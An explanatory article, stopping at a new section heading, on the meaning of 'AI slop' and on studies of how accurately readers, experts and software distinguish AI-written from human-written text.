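# Low-quality AI writing: why readers often miss it, and what that shows about judging text by its surface

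## What counts as low-quality AI writing, and what is a surface cue?

Low-quality AI writing, commonly called "slop", is text from a language model that reads smoothly but gives its reader little or nothing to use. It is usually mass-produced. Language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. People use them for emails, reports, school essays, news articles and product pages, and much of the result is useful. People wrote empty prose long before computers did, so whether a text is any good is a separate question from whether a machine wrote it.

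### How a language model writes

A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. After "The capital of Australia is", a trained model gives "Canberra" a high probability because that word best fits its training data. Grammar, idiom and the usual form of a report or a condolence letter appear in that data millions of times, so a model almost always gets them right. A particular fact may appear there once, never, or in a wrong version. The model still produces a next word, and a sentence with the wrong name or date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

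Current systems can avoid many such errors by looking things up and checking a draft before they answer, but they cannot supply information that nobody gave them. If a manager asks for 300 words on a project's progress and tells the model nothing about the project, the model will write something fluent based only on what progress reports usually look like.

### How "slop" got its present meaning

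According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant "soft mud" in the 1700s, food waste (as in pig slop) in the 1800s, and later any product of little value. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, a study of how Reddit users talk about AI content, Li and Banks (2026) found that the word's earliest use on the anonymous forum 4chan was in February 2010. People online used it to insult films and other culture they thought lazy and all alike. After programs that turn a written description into a picture came out in 2022, people began using the insult for AI images.

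"Slop" came into wider use in 2024. In *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) found "AI-generated slop" in a Rolling Stone article from that January. The note also reprinted a 6 May post by a writer called deepfates, who expected "slop" to become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. He wrote that not all AI content is slop, just as not all promotional content is spam, and that the name fits material that is mindlessly generated and pushed on someone who didn't ask for it. His example was an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists.

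Oxford shortlisted "slop" in 2024, but it lost to "brain rot". Merriam-Webster chose it as word of the year for 2025, as did the American Dialect Society in January 2026. "AI slop" had been a nominee a year earlier, according to Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, and by 2025 the word could stand without "AI". Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* adds a caution from history. In the 1700s, poor writers around London's Grub Street wrote whatever sold, and Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary made "grubstreet" a synonym for inferior work, yet Johnson, Defoe and Swift all wrote for that market. The article also complains that people now call anything AI makes "slop".

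Merriam-Webster's definition requires the content to be of low quality and to come from AI, usually in quantity. Willison's depends on whether anyone reviewed the text and whether the recipient wanted it. Readers who have only the text can make some judgement about its quality, but they can seldom tell whether anyone reviewed it.

### Two attempts at a definition

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that slop can be precisely defined. They instead describe a family resemblance, a set of properties that typical cases share. The first is superficial competence, meaning that the product looks as if it took skill but lacks substance, craft or an intention to communicate. Their example from writing is the AI-generated work memo with good grammar. The others are asymmetric effort, meaning that the product took far less work than it would have without AI, and mass producibility,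 meaning that it can be made in bulk for a mass audience. Only the apparent competence is visible on the page. A reader has to check whether substance, craft or intention is missing, and effort and scale are facts about how the text was produced.

The same authors think critics dismiss slop too quickly. Many people would enjoy specialised content whose audience is too small to pay for making it, and AI brings the cost of making it close to zero. They call this a social function, but not all the functions they list are benefits. The list also includes helping employees produce reports they do not believe in and dictators produce propaganda. They also argue that slop may have aesthetic value. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg condemned kitsch, cheap formulaic culture for the urban masses, and his examples included Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell, who now has his own museum.

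In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) agree with Kommers and colleagues that slop deserves study but reject most of their other claims. They object to one of Kommers and colleagues' examples, in which a child enjoys an AI-generated video of their own father dancing in his underwear. They argue that the video doesn't fit the definition of slop it is meant to illustrate, because it was made for one private viewer and its obvious joke shows communicative intent. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Kommers and colleagues require only that slop be mass-producible, expressly allow for personal use, and count a lack of any one of substance, craft or intent as enough.

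The reply is stronger on kitsch. Critics have misjudged some low culture, but that would be just as good a reason to rehabilitate spam and clickbait, so defenders of slop need a positive reason to group it with Rockwell. Nishal and colleagues also deny that demand for slop already exists. They argue that platforms design their interfaces to create it, and they count harms to other people, such as those from energy use and the father's loss of privacy. Li and Banks coded enjoyment 68 times in their collection of 516 Reddit posts and comments, but that doesn't show where the enjoyment came from.

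Most of that dispute concerns pictures and video. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful account for texts that people read to learn something, such as memos and news reports. They asked 19 specialists, including writers, linguists, a philosopher and language technology researchers, to define slop and list its characteristics. They coded the answers until no new codes appeared, then grouped the codes under three themes. Relevance came up most often, in nine of the 19 answers.

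| Theme | Fault | Example, after the study's guide and appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Low density | A long sentence about the "fast-paced modern world" that makes no point |
| Information utility | Poor relevance | A question about running a faster marathon gets a list of the health benefits of running |
| Information quality | Factual error | Research by a Harvard professor who does not exist |
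| Information quality | Bias, or a missing point of view | A film review that gives the budget and the star rating and no opinion |
| Style quality | Repetitive or formulaic structure | Three sentences in a row report that a project succeeded |
| Style quality | Poor coherence | Sentences on polar bears, ice cream and winter sports that never connect |
| Style quality | Wrong tone | A personal travel blog in the voice of a brochure |

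To test the scheme, the researchers hired professional copy-editors, five for a pilot and three for the main work. The editors read news articles, some written by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. They first said whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages. The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. A measure that adjusts for how rarely they said "slop" gave 0.07 to 0.21.

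The editors agreed more on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's, though some of that overlap would be expected by chance, since one editor marked over twelve passages per news article and another fewer than four. They also agreed fairly well on whether a text contained factual errors, bias, thin content or incoherence, but poorly on relevance, tone and structure. The more passages they marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop (a correlation of 0.63). So editors seem able to find many of the same defects while disagreeing about how many make a text bad. The faults that predicted the verdict also varied with the text's purpose. They were thin content, irrelevance and poor style in news articles, and factual errors and bad structure in the short answers.

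Shaib and colleagues also gave their guide to three models of the time, including GPT-5. The models labeled 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while the editors had labeled about a third. The models' agreement with the editors was near zero, but the editors' agreement with one another was too, which makes this a poor test of the models.

### Surface cue and substance

A surface cue is a feature that a reader notices without checking the content, such as grammar, tone, length, vocabulary or layout. Substance is what a text tells its reader that is true, relevant and specific. Suppose a town library posts this notice:

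> Following a thorough review of our evening service, we have introduced a more flexible timetable that better reflects how people use the library today. Early feedback has been positive, and the new arrangements are already helping visitors to get more from their time with us. We will keep listening to our community and will make further improvements where they are needed.

A reader can't tell from the passage whether the library is open at seven on Thursday, even though the grammar is correct, the tone is assured, and the sentences move sensibly from what the library did to how it went and what happens next. To notice this, a reader has to ask which evenings changed and to what hours, who gave the feedback and how many of them there were, and what would count as a needed improvement. Another check is to replace the library with a swimming pool. Every sentence still works, so none of them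 tells the reader anything specific to this library.

By contrast, "Tuesdays we now shut at 6 not 8, becuase hardly anyone came after 6" has a spelling mistake and no polite phrasing, but it contains everything the visitor needs.

Some surface features are regular enough to count. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) had 18 models answer 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each, and counted overlong answers, repeated openings, evenly sized paragraphs and stock phrases. They call these patterns surface slop, a term that does not cover truth, reasoning or usefulness. They point out that a correct answer can still sound mass-produced. Conversely, the library notice is short and free of the best-known AI phrases, but it is empty.

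### Who wrote it, is it good, and what is wrong with it?

Detection means judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which does not settle whether the text is good. A press officer could have written the library notice in 1995, and a chatbot could have written the misspelled one if somebody asked for a blunt note with a typo. Judging quality requires a purpose, since the same paragraph may work in a brochure and fail as an answer. Noticing that something is missing or false requires knowledge from outside the text. Readers can look up a false statement because it is on the page, but they will notice that the opening hours are missing only if they expected to find them.

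People confuse whether something is AI-made with whether it is low-quality. Some of the Reddit users Li and Banks studied rejected content simply because AI had made it. One commenter liked the idea behind an AI picture with a message of acceptance for trans children, but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Shaib and colleagues had to warn their copy-editors that a text is not sloppy just because they recognise it as AI-written.

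AI detectors are not a reliable test of quality either. Roongta and colleagues ran a commercial detector on a sample of their models' texts and got the same score for every one, although the models differed in the habits they had counted. *Science or Slop?* (2026) compared AI-generated scientific papers with human-written papers that leading venues had accepted. Given one of each, a detector that works from the wording picked the AI paper at most 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. AI reviewers that read the full text did no better. Measures of how well a paper's reasoning fits together reached up to 90%. The faults that gave AI papers away lay in the links between parts of a paper, where plausible prose can hide them. Since every human paper had already passed review, the result does not show that the same measures would tell AI papers from weak human ones.

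Detection studies report how often readers are right, which depends on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of AI texts that readers correctly call AI, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that they wrongly call AI. Suppose a reader sorts 100 texts, half of them AI-written, and calls 40 of the 50 AI texts and 10 of the 50 human texts "AI". The true positive rate is 80%, the false positive rate is 20%, and the reader is right about 80 of the 100 texts. Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% when half the texts are AI-written. A reader who calls every text AI also scores 50%, because they are right about all the AI texts and wrong about all the human ones.

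The proportion of flagged texts that are human-written depends on the mix of texts. If the same reader judged 100 student essays, five of them AI-written, then at the same rates the reader would flag four of those five and 19 of the 95 that students wrote themselves. Of the 23 students under suspicion, 19 would have done nothing wrong.

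## How well can readers tell AI prose from human prose?

Most people do a little better than guessing when asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In recent tests, ordinary readers were right roughly 55% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A few readers do far better, and five of them voting together misjudged one of 300 articles.

### Ordinary and professional readers

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people to judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. About 59% of the 7,943 judgements left after screening out low-quality answers were right. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". They did better on structured, factual formats than on more complex genres, and better with some models than with others. Judging more texts hardly helped, with a learning effect of only 0.1% to 0.2%. Two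 automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy.

Many people write a draft and have AI improve it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers notice. The study took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's much smaller Gemma 3, rework each one under four instructions, which gave 48 altered posts. Each of 214 participants (20 of them from a pilot) saw one original and three altered posts. After rating the posts for other qualities, they rated how much they agreed that a human had written each one entirely without AI.

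Participants recognised 67.3% of the originals as human but only 43.0% of the altered posts as altered, and they were right about 49.1% of all posts. A score of 50% is not the right baseline for guessing here, because participants could also answer "don't know", which they did 13.2% of the time, and because three posts in four were altered. Someone who assumed that a person wrote everything would have scored only 25%.

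Participants suspected altered posts in 43.0% of judgements and originals in 22.4% (48 of 214), so an altered post was about twice as likely to arouse suspicion. These rates do not depend on the mix of altered and original posts. With an even mix, and leaving out the "don't knows", participants would have been right about 63% of the time. There were only six originals, so one unusual post could change these figures a good deal.

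Specialists reading in their own field did no better. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), Hack, Resnik and colleagues removed the title, authors and journal from 15 recent urology papers and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a new abstract for every paper. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these 45 abstracts mixed with the 15 published ones. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and wrongly suspected 37.6% of the published ones.

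The urologists correctly identified 56.8% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written, 50.9% of Gemini's and 40.0% of Claude's. They also suspected 37.6% of the human abstracts, so they flagged Claude's only slightly more often than human ones. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right. They also didn't agree about which abstracts to suspect. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, was −0.009, about what chance would produce.

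The study had only eight readers. When the researchers left out one who often answered "unsure", the gap between human abstracts and those by GPT-5.5 and Gemini became statistically significant. Only the result for Claude held with and without that reader. Hack and colleagues also summarise a sister study of ear, nose and throat abstracts, in which 20 clinicians were right 44.7% of the time and misjudged human abstracts more often than AI ones.

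The evidence that readers can't tell AI news from human news is weaker than it looks. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) built a website called JudgeGPT, where people read news items and rated each on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". They collected 2,318 judgements on human texts and on texts from six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and some small open models. Average scores for human and AI texts were almost identical, and the researchers concluded that people cannot tell them apart.

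But about 98% of the items came from machines. If the judgements followed that mix, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, and a sample that small could miss a modest difference. The published counts are also inconsistent. With 1,054 participants, 2,318 judgements is about two each, yet the researchers report a minimum of five and a median of 12.

*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a second paper on the same platform, reports that 504 participants recognised 58.4% of AI texts. That figure means little without the share of human texts they wrongly labelled as AI.

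The studies that can be compared agree fairly well. On an even mix of human and AI texts, the urologists would have been right about 56% of the time, compared with 59% in TURING and 63% for the LinkedIn readers who gave a definite answer. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had already reported near-chance results for job, dating and holiday-rental profiles in 2023.

### Readers who do far better

An average of 56% could mean that everyone is slightly better than a coin, or that most people guess and a few know what to look for. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) shows that some readers do know what to look for. The study used five batches of 60 articles. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, at similar lengths. Freelancers,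 paid $2 an article, labelled each one as human or AI, rated their confidence, highlighted clues and explained their decision in a paragraph.

Russell and colleagues hired five people for the first batch, which used GPT-4o. Four of them never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. These non-experts had a true positive rate of 56.7% and a false positive rate of about 52%, so they labeled just over half of both the AI and the human texts as AI-generated. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The fifth person edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, who did similarly well. Together, these five experts had a true positive rate of 92.7% and a false positive rate of about 4%, without any training or feedback.

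The later batches were harder. They used articles from another company's model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), GPT-4o articles with an extra round of paraphrasing, and articles from o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the last batch, the researchers asked the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that someone using the guidebook would mistake for human writing. Over all five batches, the experts' majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

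Individual experts were less reliable. One caught all the Claude articles and 93.3% of the paraphrased articles, but only 16.7% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the o1-Pro articles written to evade the guidebook. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both freely. Another expert, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on spotting words that AI overuses. On the Claude batch, this reader's true positive rate fell to 80% and the false positive rate rose to 30%. Part of an expert's skill therefore comes from familiarity with particular models and can become outdated when a new one appears.

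| Study | Readers | Texts | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 4 non-experts | Articles, GPT-4o | 56.7% | about 52% |
| Russell and colleagues | 5 experts | Articles, GPT-4o | 92.7% | about 4% |
| Joos and colleagues | 214 LinkedIn users | Posts edited by two models | 43.0% | 22.4% |
| Hack and colleagues | 8 urologists | Abstracts by three models | 49.3% | 37.6% |

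Someone who guesses will have about the same number in each of the last two columns. The non-experts come close to that, and only the experts have numbers that are far apart.

The study had only five experts, and the researchers recruited four of them because they resembled one who had done well. It therefore shows that such readers exist, but not what share of frequent AI users are this good. The articles were professionally edited American non-fiction of under 1,000 words, and the model had only a title and subtitle to work from. A writer who gave the model notes and then revised the draft would probably leave fewer signs of AI use.

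*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on a wider range of texts. Its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy in telling AI text from human text across 16 datasets, which covered nine languages and nine subject areas, though they did not always prefer the human text. The study was designed to find the upper limit of human accuracy, so the figure describes capable readers, not typical ones. Human and AI texts differed most in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. Explaining these differences to the models in the prompt partly closed the gap in more than half of the cases.

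Readers can also improve with feedback. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its original author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants tried to pick the human passage in each of 17 pairs. Those told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those told their results only at the end. In the first group the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with every pair, while the second group did not improve.

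Feedback also changed how participants' confidence related to their accuracy. Without it, they did worst when they felt most certain, and were right less than half the time when they rated their confidence at the top of the seven-point scale. A few were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a mistaken rule, which feedback would have exposed. However, the participants were mostly students and recent graduates, and Milička and colleagues note that feedback had not helped in the Jakesch experiments.

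### Majority votes and the value of a flag

The near-perfect record of Russell's experts is due in large part to majority voting. Suppose five judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All five are right with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.590. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.328, because any of the five could be the one who is wrong. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 0.073. The majority is right in all three cases, so its vote is correct with probability 0.991.

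Individually, the five experts averaged about 91% accuracy over the 300 articles, including the one whom o1-Pro fooled. If five judges were each right 90% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be wrong on two or three of 300 articles. The experts' vote was wrong on one. Voting helped partly because they looked for different things. One watched for the names that models often give invented people, another for lists of three, and another for whether quotations sounded natural.

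In practice, however, errors are never fully independent. The panel made its one mistake because the three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure all found too little evidence there to call the article AI-written. If all five experts had always made the same mistakes, the panel would have been no more accurate than one of its members.

Voting also does little to help weak judges. If each reader is right 59% of the time, the TURING average, a majority vote of five independent readers is right about 67% of the time. If each reader recognises a text as AI only 40% of the time, as the urologists did with Claude's abstracts, a majority of five would recognise it just 32% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer each reader is more likely to give.

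As with the student essays in the previous section, the chance that a reader's suspicion is right depends on the share of texts that are AI-written. If 200 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, a reader like Russell's non-experts flags 113 of those 200 (56.7%) and 416 of the 800 human texts (52%). Only 21% of those 529 flags are right, barely more than the 20% expected from flagging texts at random. An expert flags 185 of the AI texts and 32 of the human ones, so 85% of the expert's flags are right, but about one in seven still falls on someone who wrote the text themselves.

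| Share of texts that are AI-written | Non-expert's flags that are right | Expert's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 55% |
| 20% | 21% | 85% |
| 50% | 52% | 96% |

These expert figures come from the first and easiest batch. Over all five batches, the experts averaged a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which would lower the middle figure from 85% to about 80%. The panel as a whole wrongly accused none of the 150 human writers, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, which matters to a university that checks thousands of essays.

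### Why the results differ so much

Some of the spread comes from differences in how readily people answer "AI". The LinkedIn participants assumed a human author unless something made them doubt it, while Russell's non-experts were not reluctant to answer "AI". The LinkedIn participants called originals human three times as often as AI (144 judgements to 48) and split almost evenly on the altered posts (275 to 276). They were also twice as likely to call an altered post "definitely" human as to call an original "definitely" AI.

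Two readers who see the same differences between texts can catch different shares of AI text, because one needs stronger evidence before calling a text AI. That reader will make fewer false accusations but miss more AI text. The share of AI text that readers catch can therefore mislead on its own. Russell's non-experts caught 56.7% and the LinkedIn readers 43.0%, but only the LinkedIn readers showed some ability to tell AI text from human text.

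Recognition also depends on the model, but the ranking of models differs between studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest of three models for the urologists to recognise. On LinkedIn it was easier to recognise than Gemma 3 under all four instructions, with readers catching 48.9% of its posts and 37.2% of Gemma's. Joos and colleagues think Claude's writing may be more polished and therefore easier to recognise. Claude also altered the posts more heavily than Gemma did. The urologists may have recognised GPT-5.5's abstracts by how many numbers they contained, about 66 on average against 30 in the human ones.

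Telling a model not to sound like AI can backfire. Readers flagged 44.6% of LinkedIn posts as AI-written when a model had refined them with that instruction, and 38.7% when it had refined them without it.

Genre affected accuracy in TURING, and it probably explains part of the difference between other studies. Length is harder to assess, since each of these studies mostly used one kind of text. A longer text gives readers more chances to notice a repeated habit than an abstract or a 100-word extract does. But length seems to help only readers who know what to look for, since Russell's non-experts read whole articles and did no better than chance.

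Readers may also judge the source better when they take longer. In the second JudgeGPT paper, Loth and colleagues found that participants who answered within 34 seconds judged the source correctly 47.8% of the time, while slower participants did so 56.4% of the time. They did not test whether this difference was statistically reliable. Participants also recognised AI-written news more often when it was false (58.6%) than when it was true (44.6%), perhaps because they took an implausible story as a sign of AI writing.

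Only a narrow kind of experience seems to help. The one senior urologist in the group was right 54.9% of the time, and the seven trainees 52.3%. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they recognised it. The two JudgeGPT papers report different results on whether familiarity with fake news helps. In the first, people who said they were familiar with it judged the source of a text more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). In the second, the correlation was below 0.12.

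Unlike the other readers, Russell's experts regularly used language models for writing, in jobs such as editing and copywriting. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day always knows that a chatbot wrote them. This is probably much like the feedback the Czech participants received, but over thousands of texts instead of 17.

### When nobody asks who wrote the text

In all these tests, readers are asked to think about authorship, which they usually aren't in everyday reading. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied what happens when the question does not come up. They asked 647 Americans to imagine that someone called Alex had emailed them a thank-you note as a friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter, or feedback on a marketing project. GPT-4o had written every email. One group was told nothing about who wrote the email, a second that Alex had written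 it word by word, a third that AI had generated all of it, and a fourth that it could be either. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence.

Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings, so that 0 is the average for all participants. People who believed that Alex had written the email gave an average rating of 0.39, and people who knew it was AI-generated gave −0.94. Those who received no information gave 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first group. They probably didn't suspect AI, since people who knew about it rated the email much lower. Just mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the average to 0.13.

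The researchers used that last figure to estimate how strongly the fourth group suspected AI. If people who are unsure mix the two impressions according to how likely they think each one is, then

suspicion = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94),

which is about one in five. So even after a reminder that AI might have written the email, people behaved as if it was about four times more likely that Alex had. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

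The measure is indirect because it records what people thought of Alex, not whether they would have recognised the email as AI-written. The scenarios were also imaginary. A second experiment brought the total to more than 1,300 people, and Molnar summarised both experiments in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, published by Katie Couric Media. Once told that AI had written a message, people who used AI at least every other day lowered their opinion of the sender slightly less than people who rarely or never used it. When nobody told them, the frequent users were no more suspicious than the others that AI had written it.

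*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. When the messages were of professional quality and nobody disclosed that AI had written them, readers did not suspect it.

In the LinkedIn study, 64% of participants said afterwards that they had judged how trustworthy and transparent the posts were by whether they sounded like AI. This seems to suggest that readers do notice AI prose, but the researchers had already asked participants to identify the AI posts, which may have shaped what they remembered. Joos and colleagues think that people scrolling through a real feed would notice even less than their participants did. Molnar considers universities a likely exception, since people there may already be looking for AI.

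### Models from 2026 and the effect of rewording

The newest models in these experiments date from the spring of 2026. Hack and colleagues generated their abstracts on 26 and 27 April, and Joos and colleagues used one of the same models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to edit LinkedIn posts. Neither result may hold for models released later in the year, since recognition varied so much between models that were available at the same time. Russell's experts read text from 2024 models, so their success does not show that similar readers would do as well now.

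Software can still find clear differences between human writing and text from 2026 models, including some that remain after rewording. Detectors that rely on wording are very good at recognising unedited AI text, but rewording can defeat them. To test whether other differences last, Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, collected 2,250 company blog posts published before ChatGPT existed and inferred a brief that could have led to each one. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote a post from each brief, producing 11,250 AI versions.

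Madler next had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about every post, covering which points it makes, in what order, with what evidence and in what voice. In a check, the model's answers closely matched a human annotator's. Madler then trained a separate program to tell human from AI posts using only the 176 questions about structure and none about writing style. On posts from companies it had not seen in training, the program scored 97.0 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of each kind of post it finds with how often it is right when it names that kind. It still scored 96.1 after each model had reworded its own posts. It also correctly identified the source of a post, one of five models or a human, 68.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

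*Science or Slop?* similarly found that, in scientific papers, the links between parts of a paper identified AI writing more reliably than the wording did. Madler's rewording test was fairly mild, however, because the models changed the words but mostly kept the points in the same order. A person who reorganised the argument might remove much of what the program relies on. The human posts are also four to 18 years old, so some of the difference may reflect changing fashions in company blogs. Madler works at a search-marketing firm, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

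Even with those reservations, human and AI texts do differ, despite readers' poor scores at telling them apart. In Madler's collection, human posts tended to have unusual structures, while posts from all five models mostly used a few common ones. A reader who sees only one post can't tell that thousands of others follow the same plan, but someone who edits AI drafts every working day has read enough of them to notice.

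## Which cues do readers use to guess who wrote a text?

Most readers judge who wrote a text by its tone, its grammar and how personal it sounds. A few of these cues separate AI writing from human writing, but others are unrelated to authorship, and some suggest the wrong author. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) demonstrates this most clearly, though the models it used are now long out of date. It reported six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short personal profiles.

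### Dating, job and holiday-rental profiles

Half of the profiles in the three main experiments were real, written by Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the site Guru. The other half came from models that the researchers had trained further on such profiles, GPT-2 for Airbnb and GPT-3 for the other two sites. Each profile was 30 to 90 words long. Participants rated each one on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written", and the researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion.

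Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. In the dating experiment, half of them could earn $3 on top of their $1.40 fee by judging at least nine of 12 profiles correctly, but they did no better than the rest. In the freelancing experiment, half learned after every answer whether they had been right, which made no difference either, although feedback later helped Czech readers who compared two passages side by side.

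Yet the participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict (Fleiss's kappa of 0.07), so they weren't simply guessing. Their accuracy was too close to chance for this agreement to come from spotting the real author. They must have shared some rules of thumb that had little to do with who wrote the profile.

To find these rules, the researchers first asked participants to explain one of their judgements. In a sample of 800 explanations, 40% referred to content, 28% to grammar and 24% to tone. Participants took mentions of family and life experience, warmth and the word "I" as signs of a human, and an impersonal or monotonous style as a sign of AI. About 7% of explanations treated errors as a sign of a bad machine, while 5% treated them as a sign of a fallible person.

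People are often wrong about why they made a judgement, so the researchers also worked backwards from the judgements. They measured about 180 features of the profiles and paid another 1,300 people to mark which profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. They then narrowed the list to 15 features and ran two regressions, one on whether participants suspected AI and the other on whether AI had written the profile. Each regression estimated how much a feature changes the odds of the outcome when the other features stay the same. A valid cue should change the odds of both outcomes in the same direction.

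| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
| Repetition | +8.3% | +47.0% |
| Grammatical mistakes | +4.8% | −14.9% |
| Unusual word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% |
| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% |
| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −7.5% | no reliable change |
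| Family words | −9.0% | no reliable change |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing, though they gave repetition far too little weight. They also took mistakes, unusual word pairs and long words as signs of AI, when all of these pointed to a human author. They got contractions backwards too. Readers thought a profile was more likely to be human if it mentioned family or used the first person, but neither cue helps to identify the author.

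All these effects on readers are small. The researchers correctly predicted 57.6% of participants' judgements from the features, so the shared rules explain only a modest part of how people judged.

Even so, people's judgements were predictable enough to exploit. In three further experiments, the researchers had the same models write many profiles, then used software trained on the earlier judgements to pick the 20% that people were most likely to take for human. Participants judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people and 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles. One of the selected profiles begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and later contains the ungrammatical phrase "very well at reading people".

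### Were there no cues left, or did readers use the wrong ones?

Jakesch and colleagues considered two explanations for the near-chance scores. AI text might have become too similar to human text to tell apart, or it might still have contained clues that readers missed because they were looking at the wrong features.

In these profiles, nonsense and repetition were more common in AI writing than in human writing. People who marked faults without thinking about authorship called AI profiles nonsensical in 13.6% of ratings, compared with 9.6% for human profiles. One AI-written profile described a host who loved "the snow that we get to ski during the summer". The same raters called AI profiles repetitive in 12.7% of ratings, compared with 7.1% for human profiles. A rule that labelled a profile AI-written whenever at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive would have been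 right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants who guessed authorship.

The gain is smaller than it looks because the rule pools the opinions of two or three people. If one person applied it alone and never found the same profile both nonsensical and repetitive, they would flag 26.3% of the AI profiles and 16.7% of the human ones. They would be correct about 55% of the time, so the cues were useful but weak.

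Today's leading models seldom write that kind of nonsense, so the question needs newer evidence. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work on tasks in three-member text chats. In some groups, one or two members were undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants identified 31.7% of their AI teammates as AI and mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI.

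In groups of two people and one AI, software that measured features of the messages identified the AI 95.3% of the time, while guessing would succeed a third of the time. Participants relied on speed, fluency and whether replies seemed scripted. They tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but speed did not reliably separate the AI from the people in these groups. They also tended to take chatty teammates for humans, although a chatty style pointed strongly to AI.

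The software had an advantage, though, because it had learned from labelled examples and used measures such as the share of small grammatical words, which nobody counts during a conversation. Its success shows that there were clues, but not that an attentive person could have noticed them.

Some language models can also find the clues in ordinary texts. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 that the same models had written. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2% accuracy, although the models as a group had more trouble with texts by newer models. Some of their mistakes were similar to those human readers make. They associated tidy, generic writing with AI, and they sometimes mistook AI text for human because it contained specific detail. Jakesch's participants also mentioned specific detail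 more often than any other sign of a human author, in 14% of explanations. But a model can easily invent a detail, so one the reader hasn't checked is weak evidence of a human author.

### Folk theories of AI style

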